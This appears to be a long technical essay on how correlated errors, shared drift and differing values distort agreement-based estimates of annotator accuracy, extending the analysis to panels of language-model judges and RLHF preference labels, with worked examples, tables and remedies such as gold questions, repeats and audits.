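Windows and filters change which labels an analyst counts, but not the argument that leads from agreement to accuracy. That argument has three premises:

1. Every item has one correct label, the same for all labellers. The product of two labels is then +1 if both labellers are right or both are wrong, and −1 otherwise.
2. A labeller is no more likely to err on items that another labeller gets wrong than on other items. The average product is then θ_i θ_j.
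3. Labellers are right more often than they are wrong, which settles the sign.

The first premise fails when raters legitimately want different things, as they may when they compare chatbot answers. The second fails far more widely. Without it, the pair correlation is

C_ij = θ_i θ_j + c_ij,

where c_ij is the covariance of V_i and V_j, the two labellers' records of being right (+1) or wrong (−1). It is positive when they tend to err on the same items. Agreement reveals only the sum, so an analyst can't tell skill from shared error. As Mazzetto and colleagues put it, votes may agree because the labellers are accurate, because they are all inaccurate, or because they rely on similar decision processes. They also point out that methods which assume independence have worked well in practice. That is easier to believe of the final labels than of the error rates, since quite different weights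 can produce the same labels.

### Two labellers who share their work

The usual three labellers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose labellers 2 and 3 start comparing answers. Each keeps the same error rate, but the correlation between their answers rises from 0.24 to 0.70. They now agree on 85% of items instead of 62%, and are both wrong on 17.5% instead of 6%. Labeller 1 still works alone, so the correlations with labellers 2 and 3 stay at 0.48 and 0.32.

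| Labeller | True error rate | Triplet formula before | Triplet formula after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The honest labeller is the most accurate but now appears to be the least accurate. A vote weighted by these estimates always follows labeller 2 and is wrong on 20% of items, whereas following labeller 1 would reduce the error rate to 10%.

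The formula gives labeller 2 a reliability of 1.02, which is impossible and might alert the analyst. But the estimate exceeds 1 only when the correlation between labellers 2 and 3 is above 0.67. Milder copying produces wrong estimates that look reasonable.

An adaptive window makes the problem worse. With the settings that Mazzetto and colleagues used, and if we ignore noise, their doubling rule would detect the jump in correlation after about 250 items and then discard the good data from before the jump.

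Labellers can make the same mistakes without knowing each other. If two crowd workers paste every item into the same language model, they always agree, even though the model is wrong 20% of the time. The formula then gives both of them an error rate of 0 and labeller 1 an error rate of 0.26. If they adopted the model halfway through a project, they would seem to become perfect while labeller 1 got worse.

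With a fourth labeller, the analyst can check for copying. If all four err independently, C_12 C_34, C_13 C_24 and C_14 C_23 are equal, because each is the product of the same four reliabilities. If labeller 4 has an error rate of 0.4, all three products should be 0.038, but copying raises the last to 0.112. Once all four have labelled the same thousand items, this gap is about three standard errors. The check doesn't show whether labellers 2 and 3 agree too much or labellers 1 and 4 do, so the analyst also needs a fifth labeller or some outside knowledge, such as who shares an office.

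If the analyst knows which labellers' errors are linked, the triplet formula still works for triplets that do not contain both labellers in a linked pair. Fu and colleagues' algorithm uses only these triplets, which it identifies from a graph of the links that the user supplies or estimates from the votes. Labellers 1, 2 and 4 give the correct error rate of 0.1 for labeller 1, but the estimate is less precise because labeller 4 is weak. At a thousand items the standard error for labeller 1 rises from 0.025 to 0.049, so the same precision takes almost four times as many items.

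Rotating partners is another remedy. In a group of ten where everyone works with each colleague equally often, each person shares only a ninth of their items with any one colleague, and an excess correlation of 0.46 shrinks to about 0.05. The analyst can also compare how often two people agree when they work together and when they work apart, as with the Setswana tweets that students labelled within a minute of each other. Error rates can then be estimated only from the items labelled apart. Rotation takes scheduling effort, and leaving out the items labelled together discards some data.

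Rotating pairs of labellers doesn't make their labels independent if one labeller sees the other's answer. In *Improving quality of care through improved audit and feedback*, a plan for analysing interviews, a second coder reviews the first coder's work and agrees or disagrees with each code. Pairs rotate so that nobody always has the same reviewer, and a full rotation takes 24 interviews. But a tired reviewer who accepts every code would still produce perfect agreement.

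### A misreading that everyone shares

Suppose that all three labellers work alone but come to misread the same kind of item. For example, the guidelines count sarcastic praise as negative, but all three start treating it as positive. If such items make up 15% of the total, the error rates rise from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.22, 0.29 and 0.36. On sarcastic items each labeller now gives the opposite of the answer they would have given before, so any two of them agree as often as they did before. The pair correlations don't change, and the formula still returns 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.

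This drift can't be detected from the agreement rates. Collecting more data, shortening the window or adding a fourth labeller doesn't help, because the three products in the copying check also stay equal.

Psychologists who train people to record behaviour have known about this problem for decades. Hillen and colleagues, in *Guidelines for reporting research using Systematic Coding of Observed human Behaviour*, define consensual coder drift as coders adjusting their interpretations to agree better with one another. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* describes an experiment that produced this drift. Observers worked in pairs, and the researchers compared each pair's records with each other and with a prepared answer key. The researchers told some pairs both results, some only how well they agreed with each other, and some neither.

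| Feedback | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores | rose | rose |
| Agreement within the pair only | rose | fell |
| None | fell | fell |

The middle row is the dangerous case for an agreement-based estimator, which would show annotators improving while their accuracy got worse. Many annotation projects give this kind of feedback when they show annotators how often they agree with colleagues and ask them to discuss the differences.

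Wildman's 1970s thesis, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, found similar signs among sixteen students who recorded disruptive behaviour in videos of nursery-school children. A graduate student trained four pairs, and the other four pairs trained themselves. Students agreed with their partners on 70% of records and with people from other pairs on 62%. Average agreement was 66% under both kinds of training, yet the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. The two groups were applying the same code differently, and agreement within either group didn't reveal this. Agreement also rose from 61% to 69% over the six days, but without an answer key for the videos, the study can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

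Repeated items can reveal a shared change that agreement between labellers misses. The analyst mixes in items from the first week and checks whether labellers still give the same answers. If labeller 1's ordinary mistakes are independent each time, labeller 1 repeats an earlier answer on 82% of items when nothing has changed and on 72% after the shift on sarcasm. Roughly 110 repeats would usually be enough to detect this drop. In practice, labellers often repeat their own mistakes, which raises both percentages.

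Having annotators label the same item twice means paying for both labels and spacing the repeats so that people don't remember their answers. Repeats can't show which of two answers was correct, and they miss a misreading that an annotator has had from the start. Ellgring (1978), in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, notes that one person's observations can be consistent and stable and still differ from everyone else's. Annotation projects seldom use repeats. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed research on language data and found that it rarely reports how consistent annotators are with themselves.

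Some projects monitor drift by measuring agreement between coders, which does not detect drift that the coders share. *The Digital Information Environment of Lung Cancer and Lung Cancer Screening*, a protocol for coding social media posts, has a second coder recode ten randomly chosen posts from every hundred. If chance-corrected agreement falls by 0.10, the team meets to recalibrate. This sample is very small, so a single extra disagreement lowers the raw agreement rate by ten percentage points.

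Rotating coders between pairs can stop each pair from forming its own convention, but it doesn't solve this problem either. In *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding*, Dou, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) had a pair of school students, a pair of undergraduates and a pair of academics classify the same 300 short videos about nicotine pouches. In a discussion afterwards, the coders said that the teams had developed different ways of resolving doubtful cases, and suggested rotating the pairs. If coders mix freely, they will probably all settle on one convention, which may not be the one in the guidelines.

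### Errors that depend on the class or the item

Labellers can also err together without any contact or common habit, simply because some items are harder than others.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and three labellers are each right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Each has an overall error rate of 25%. Any two of them agree on 82% of items in the first class and 52% in the second, or 67% overall, so the pair correlation is 0.34. The formula takes its square root, 0.58, and gives an error rate of 21%. The labellers' errors are independent given the true class, but become dependent when the formula mixes two classes with different error rates.

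The estimates can be much further off if the labellers favour different classes. Suppose labeller 3 is right 60% of the time on the first class and 90% on the second, so that all three still err on 25% of items. Labeller 3's correlation with each of the others falls to 0.16. The formula then gives error rates of 21% for labellers 1 and 2 and 36% for labeller 3. A project that dismissed people on this basis would lose labeller 3 for having an unusual threshold, even though labeller 3 is as accurate as the others.

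In this case the remedy takes almost no extra work. If the analyst uses covariances, as Parisi and colleagues do, every pair of labellers has a covariance of 0.25 and the formula gives each labeller an error rate of 25%. Dawid and Skene's model also handles classes that are not equally common, but estimating it takes more labels.

Differences in difficulty within a class are harder to deal with, because no label records them. If labellers err on 5% of easy items and 45% of hard ones, and a fifth of the items are hard, their true error rate is 13%, but the formula gives 10%. If the share of hard items then doubles, the true rate rises by eight points to 21%, while the estimate rises by only five, to 15%.

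With four or more labellers, hard items can be detected from the pattern of votes. In this example, four people split two against two on 8% of items before the change. Independent labellers with an error rate of 10% would do so on fewer than 5%. The exam-style models of Wullschleger and colleagues use patterns like this to estimate each item's difficulty.

Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, let each annotator's reliability depend on the text of the item. One neural network predicts the correct label from the text, and another predicts whether a given annotator will label that text correctly. The model can therefore represent a specialist who labels medical sentences very well but is mediocre on others. In their tests on simulated and real annotators, it identified correct labels and the least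 reliable annotators more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

The model requires the content of the items and has so many parameters that Li and colleagues first train it on labels from a simpler method, such as a majority vote. It also assumes that an annotator who is unreliable on an item picks a label at random. If a text misleads everyone into the same wrong answer, the model will start from that answer when first trained on the majority vote, and the assumption of random errors won't help it detect the mistake.

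### Nine language models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether language models from different companies give independent opinions. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer.

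The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Kohli computed the correlation φ between the errors of each pair, which averaged 0.39, and converted it into an effective number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited panel of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The same measure was 5.8 for the human annotators.

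All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. On two further sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but someone without the answers wouldn't have known which model was best.

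Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings, because the human majority is a debatable standard for items on which people disagree. Some items may also be hard. Kohli tested this second possibility by letting error rates in the simulation vary with how much the humans disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. A shared habit of calling pairs of sentences contradictory seems to explain more. It produced half of the confusions on the items that every model got wrong, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions.

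Aggregating the labels with Dawid and Skene's method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. These methods weight each labeller by how often that labeller is wrong, not by whether the others are wrong on the same items. Kohli cites CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that models the correlations between judges and reduced aggregation errors by up to 25%.

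Shared mistakes harm the estimated error rates as much as they harm the labels. In a task with two labels, three models that are each wrong 32% of the time and correlated this strongly would have pair correlations of 0.47. The triplet formula would then give an error rate of 16%, half the true rate.

### What logic alone can rule out

Some conclusions from disagreement hold even when labellers' errors aren't independent. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of items on which they disagree. In the copying example, labellers 1 and 3 disagree on 34% of items, so at least one of them has an error rate of 17% or more.

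Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The method goes through every possible answer key and every possible score for each labeller, and keeps only the combinations that fit the observed answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this method to build an alarm that goes off only when the observed answers imply that at least one judge falls below a required standard, so it can't give a false alarm.

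When labellers agree completely, the method cannot rule out any estimates of their error rates. Labellers who copy each other or drift together disagree less, so the method can rule out fewer estimates. Even in the copying example, where the labellers still often disagree, the false estimates of 0.27, 0 and 0.16 satisfy every condition of this kind.

The published demonstration also overstates its result. Two graders, one of them GPT-4, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could choose answer a, answer b or a tie. One grader's totals were 5, 10 and 10, and GPT-4's were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm requiring more than 46% accuracy on every label would have gone off. But if the true totals were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of the items with each label. The alarm's logic is sound, but these totals justify an alarm only if the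 required accuracy is above two thirds.

### Paying for some correct answers

None of these checks can detect a misreading that all the labellers have shared from the beginning. Someone has to supply correct answers to detect that, and the practical question is how many are needed.

Suppose a project mixes in gold questions, whose answers it knows, and wants an 80% chance of noticing that someone's error rate has risen by ten points, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it already knows the old error rate, the usual approximation gives:

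| Error rate before and after | Gold questions needed | Items labelled meanwhile, if 1 in 20 is gold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 140 | 2,800 |

If the project also has to estimate the old rate from gold questions, the number in the first row rises to about 160 questions before the change and 160 after it. With only ten gold questions, as in the CIFAR-10H photograph task, the test would detect a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 about one time in eight. A project that tests fifty labellers every week at this significance level should also expect two or three false alarms a week.

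Labellers must not be able to recognise the gold questions. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained eighteen students to code videos of mothers and children until they matched an answer key on at least 70% of entries. When the students moved on to what they believed was real data collection, agreement with the key fell by an average of 16%, dropping at once and then staying fairly level. Students who knew that the researchers would check them on certain days did better on those days than on the days before and after, so announced checks overstated the quality of the rest of their work. Telling other students that a random fifth of their sheets would be checked did not prevent the fall.

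Gold questions must also include the kind of item that labellers misread. A set without sarcastic posts would miss the shared shift, and a set that experts chose because the answers were obvious might miss it too.

An expert audit avoids that problem by drawing finished items at random. In the sarcasm example, the share of wrong labels from the best weighted vote rises from 10% to 22%. An expert who relabelled about 50 random items would have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, and one audit covers the whole group. The audit doesn't show which labeller changed, though, and expert time is expensive. Experts can share a convention too. Taplin and Reid's answer key came from two researchers who replayed each passage they disagreed on until they settled on one answer.

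Gold questions can also measure how much labellers' mistakes depend on each other. On a hundred gold questions, labellers 2 and 3 from the copying example would both be wrong on about 17, compared with six if their mistakes were independent. The analyst could estimate the excess covariance from these answers, subtract it from the observed correlation of 0.70 and apply the triplet formula as before. But with a hundred questions, the noise in this covariance estimate alone gives the estimate of labeller 1's error rate a standard error of about 0.07, whereas counting labeller 1's mistakes on the same questions gives a standard error of 0.03.

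## Preference labels from human feedback

Companies that build chatbots collect preference labels. A person, usually called a rater in this setting, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers use these choices. They first train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

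P(raters prefer response 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_1 − r_2))).

A score lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 to 88%. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected responses. Either way, the language model also learns from the raters' mistakes.

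A choice between two responses is a binary label, so the estimators from earlier sections can process it, but some of their assumptions hold much better than others.

### Balancing the two labels

Let +1 mean that the response shown first is better. If the software randomizes the order, each label is correct on half of the comparisons, so a project can guarantee balanced labels by design.

The labeling interface should randomize the order of the two responses separately for each rater. Suppose raters pick the first response without reading on a fifth of comparisons and err on 20% of the rest. Their overall error rate is 26%. If all raters see the responses in the same order, this habit makes them err on the same comparisons more often, and the triplet formula estimates an error rate of 24%. If the order is randomized separately for each rater, the formula gives the correct 26%.

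In published preference data, the responses stored as A and B don't always win equally often. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combined the raters' labels with equal weight in MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons. Response A won 59.5% of comparisons, response B won 28.2%, and the rest were ties. An analyst can balance such labels afterwards by swapping A and B at random, but if all raters saw the responses in the same order, this doesn't correct for a habit of picking the first one.

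### Does every comparison have a correct answer?

Some comparisons clearly have a correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma and the other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a "latent true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary of differing judgements rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm with three labels: A is better, B is better, or the two tie. A rater's reliability score is their probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true labels. RGPO then gives comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. At the setting they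 used, a unanimous comparison counts 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters.

Training with RGPO instead of DPO mostly improved the models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an automatic judge, a version of Llama 3 trained on MultiPref won 35.6% of its comparisons with DPO training and 38.3% with RGPO, after a correction for response length. Some scores fell, including a Qwen model's score on a harder benchmark, which dropped from 78.2% to 77.1%.

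These gains don't show that the reliability scores are accurate. The second data set, HelpSteer2, has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels (first, second and so on) as a separate rater. Each position probably mixes labels from several people, yet the gain was slightly larger, from 28.8% to 31.8%. On both data sets, the method also classed about 30% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under unweighted voting. Much of the benefit may come from dropping close comparisons rather than from knowing who is reliable. But dropping the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about helped less, reaching only 36.1% on MultiPref.

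In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the responses raters give in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aren't stable preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

In PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a rater had scored exactly the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, where several views were reasonable and the rater settled on a different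 one each time. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive.

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but don't measure how common it is. PluriHarms, a data set of ratings of how harmful prompts are, provides better evidence of that. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

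Raters above the median for inconsistency also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than those below it. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmful-or-harmless verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret because the harm ratings and the measure of inconsistency both come from the same 0–100 scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 can rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they are careful. Random clicking would pull a rater's average towards 50, which looks lenient if most prompts deserve a higher rating. Removing any large group of raters would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

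They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their data consist of scores, and choosing between two concrete responses may be easier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested such choices directly. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers:

| First answer | Comparisons | Same response preferred again | Error rate this implies |
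| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

The last column gives the error rate p, assuming each person has a fixed preference and makes independent errors, so that two answers match with probability (1 − p)² + p². These rates are somewhat too high because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The difference between the first two rows is 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, a rater who happens to get close pairs will look about twice as error-prone as one who gets clear pairs, even if both are equally careful.

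The evidence supports assuming a latent correct answer when one response is clearly better than the other. When the responses are close in quality or the choice depends on values, an estimator still produces an error rate, but that rate can't be interpreted as how often the annotator is wrong.

### Error rates when raters hold different values

Suppose three raters each mislabel 10% of comparisons by their own standards. Raters 1 and 2 value caution, and rater 3 values directness. The more cautious response is also the more direct one in 60% of comparisons and the less direct one in the other 40%.

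The correlation between raters 1 and 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each of their correlations with rater 3 is 0.64 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.128. The triplet formula therefore gives an error rate of 0.10 for raters 1 and 2 but 0.42 for rater 3, which is almost as high as random guessing, even though rater 3 is just as careful as the other two.

If someone who shares rater 3's values replaces rater 2, raters 1 and 3 swap estimated error rates. Rater 3's falls to 0.10 and rater 1's rises to 0.42, although neither person changed. An error rate estimated from agreement therefore measures how far a rater departs from the dominant view in the pool, plus the rater's own slips. A project that dismissed raters for high estimated error rates would gradually remove minority views.

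Repeated comparisons can separate the two, because rater 3 would still give the same answer twice on 82% of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. One version assumes a single truth for each item, and another allows each annotator a different truth. Both separate the item's difficulty from the annotator's lasting tendencies and from momentary effects such as fatigue. They also provide a test of which version suits a task better, which they demonstrated on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Its value for preference labels is still unknown.

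Researchers have to decide what to estimate before they do the statistics, because a rater's "error" means something different for each target. Liu, Shi and Sun list several possible targets, including an average preference, a preference for each subgroup and a separate preference for each person.

### How often raters agree, and what errors do to the trained model

Agreement depends strongly on the task. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, while earlier projects commonly reported 60–75%. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, and their chance-corrected agreement (κ) was 0.52. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where the comparisons were meant to be objectively decidable, κ was 0.71 and all three people gave the same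 label on 70 of 100 items.

As in other labelling tasks, some of this agreement may come from shared habits. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that preference raters tend to skip the end of a response, especially if they reject it, so most of them could miss the same false statement in the last paragraph.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in UltraFeedback, which language models labelled, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and language models labelled together. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues cite rates above 20% for many data sets. Without ground truth, any such figure depends on what the researchers used in its place.

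Preference labels can be unstable, as shown by HH-RLHF, an older data set released by Anthropic. Its original raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers on 63% of comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new participants agreed with the stored labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also secretly swapped the response participants had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. This suggests that asking raters to explain their answers is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it does not show that they would have chosen differently a second time.

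Wu then reversed a random share of the HH-RLHF labels and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But its reward margin, the average amount by which it scored the preferred response above the other, halved once 16% of labels were wrong. The larger model's margin halved once 33% were wrong.

The formula for training a reward model helps explain this difference. If a share f of labels is reversed at random, a response that people prefer with probability p wins in the training data with probability ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½). With p = 0.88 and f = 0.16, this is 0.76, so the gap between the two responses' scores that fits the data falls from 2 to about 1.1. The better response still wins more than half the time, so the errors barely change the result of a test that only checks which response scores higher.

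Which pairs are mislabeled matters as well as how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller model changed its preferred response on 40% of comparisons. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed its preference on only 23%. Raters are also least consistent on close comparisons.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar resistance to random errors. Replacing 25% of labels with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark from 0.843 to 0.804. About half of the random labels would be correct by chance, so this corresponds to reversing only about 12% of all labels. Random carelessness thus mostly weakens the training signal, but errors that many raters share can change which responses the model learns to score higher, and agreement between raters is worse at detecting these shared errors.

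### Too few shared comparisons

Agreement-based estimates also require several people to judge the same comparison, but projects often avoid this to save money. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open data sets with diverse raters, each person judges a different set of responses. Huang and colleagues tested on only two data sets because few public ones have several labels for each comparison.

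Suppose a project with 50 raters sends 5% of its 100,000 comparisons to three raters each and the rest to one. The 5,000 shared comparisons produce 15,000 labels, or 300 per rater. They also produce 15,000 pairs of labels, spread over 1,225 pairs of raters, so any two raters share only about 12 comparisons on average.

If everyone's error rate is 0.2, the correlation between each pair of annotators is 0.36. An estimate of that correlation from 12 comparisons has a standard error of 0.27, so it could easily be near zero or negative. Three such estimates are too noisy to use in the triplet formula.

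Pooling works better. Comparing a rater with the two others on each of 300 shared comparisons estimates the rater's error rate with a standard error of about 0.036, assuming that the pool's average reliability is known. This is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4, but 300 comparisons are too few to divide into short windows. A window covering a tenth of the project contains 30 shared comparisons per rater, which gives a standard error of 0.11. Restoring the standard error to 0.036 in each of ten windows would require three raters to label half of all comparisons, raising the total from 110,000 labels to 200,000.

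An analyst could also compare each rater with a reward model trained on everyone else's labels. This uses all 2,200 of a rater's labels and requires no shared comparisons. Even if the reward model is wrong 30% of the time, the larger sample makes up for it:

| Part of the project | Standard error from shared comparisons | Standard error from the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.036 | 0.026 |
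| Half | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| A tenth | 0.11 | 0.08 |

These figures assume that the reward model's error rate is known and that its mistakes are independent of the rater's. The second assumption is doubtful, because a reward model trained on people who favour long answers will agree most with raters who also favour them. Even with the lower standard error of 0.08, most of the changes measured in earlier sections would be too small to detect.

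### Drift when no rater has changed

Preference raters presumably tire as other annotators do, although the direct evidence comes from other tasks. One possible sign of fatigue is lengthening runs of identical labels, which Abdulmumin and colleagues found in the Setswana tweets. This check would be much more useful if the order of the two responses were randomised. An attentive rater's choices between first and second should then look like coin tosses, with an average run of two and about nine runs of five or more in 300 comparisons. Many more long runs would suggest that the rater had stopped reading. The check requires no other rater or answer key, but it would miss a rater who clicks at random.

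Revised guidelines can change the right answer, as before. Turnover also affects the standard for preference labels, because that standard partly depends on who is in the pool. In the example with three raters, replacing one person raised the estimated error rate of another from 0.10 to 0.42. If a company hires in a new country, many of its long-serving raters could appear to get worse over a year.

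The language model under evaluation also changes. Early in training, one of its two responses may be plainly bad. Later, both may be good, and the choice becomes harder. In the reward-model formula, this means a smaller score lead:

| Score lead of the better response | Rater's error rate | Agreement between two such raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 79% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% |

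An estimator would give every rater a much higher error rate. The weighted vote is less affected. A common extension, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe, multiplies the score lead by a number β for each rater, with a larger β for more reliable raters. A rater's ideal voting weight, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the rater's error rate, then equals β times the lead. If all leads halve, so do all weights, and the vote gives the same result. An improvement in the model can therefore raise raters' estimated error rates without changing their ranking.

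To tell whether raters have become less accurate or the comparisons have become harder, a project could keep mixing in some comparisons of responses from an old version of the model. If raters agree as often as before on the old comparisons but less often on the new ones, the new comparisons are harder. This method would not require knowing the correct answers, although raters might eventually recognise the old material.

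*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) deals with changes in people's preferences rather than in their error rates. Its method gives older preference data exponentially less weight when training the language model, much like the forgetting factor discussed earlier. This makes sense if preferences have changed, but if raters have only become more careless, it gives the most weight to the worst labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the stress of reading about abuse or self-harm for long periods might make raters increasingly favour responses that offer immediate comfort. They present no data from raters to test this hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how far the same conditions apply to preference rating.

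Their calculations show why strain among raters would matter. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall share choosing it rises by three points. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift. Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample would be only about as informative as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation.

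The proposed audit tracks what raters choose over time instead of how often they agree. It checks whether preferences shift within a session, after exposure to distressing prompts, or among many raters at once, and it has to rule out changes in topic, guidelines and model version as causes. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% would take about 4,400 independent labels before the change and as many after it, and clustering could raise that number considerably. The most direct test would follow individual raters' preferences as their exposure grows, but only the companies have the data for it.

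### Checking raters against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues model effort as the share η of comparisons a rater pays attention to, and assume the rater guesses on the rest. When paying attention, the rater chooses each response as often as the whole population would, so a minority preference doesn't count as an error.

One study examined how well an expert audit could measure η. Using four real preference data sets, it estimated how evenly people would split on each comparison and calculated the fewest audited labels any method would need. On three of the data sets, any method would need at least 100 to 500 labels per rater to distinguish careful from careless work reasonably well, because many of the comparisons are so close that an attentive rater's choices look much like guesses. The fourth data set has clearer preferences and needed far fewer labels. If a rater produces 1,000 labels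 a week, a weekly audit could mean checking a large part of the work.

Their proposed alternative is to give raters some comparisons twice. If an attentive rater gives a random second answer with probability δ, the two answers match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on δ. With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater matches 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons matches 86% of the time. About 50 repeats are usually enough to tell them apart. In the three-day retest above, people matched only 68% of the time. If that is typical of attentive raters, δ is 0.64, the two rates become 68.0% and 64.4%, and telling the raters apart takes about 1,000 repeats.

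Repeats can still be more informative than an expert audit. By the paper's formulas, this holds at δ = 0.64 if the population splits more evenly than 80 to 20 on a typical comparison and the expert follows the same split. But repeats miss consistent faults, such as an annotator always choosing the longer response without reading.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose paying raters based on these checks, either with a bonus for passing a threshold or with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality. They compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can observe effort perfectly. With four times as many checks, the shortfall from that ideal falls to about half its size under the threshold bonus and about a quarter under steadily rising pay. These are mathematical results about raters who weigh pay against effort, and they don't show how real raters would respond. A related paper,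 *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), uses gold questions instead.

Chatbot users who choose between two responses can't be given gold questions or repeats, because they write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by taking the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If the population prefers the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

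½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ = 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a guesser 50%. About 40 choices from each would usually be enough to tell them apart, even if they never judged the same comparisons.

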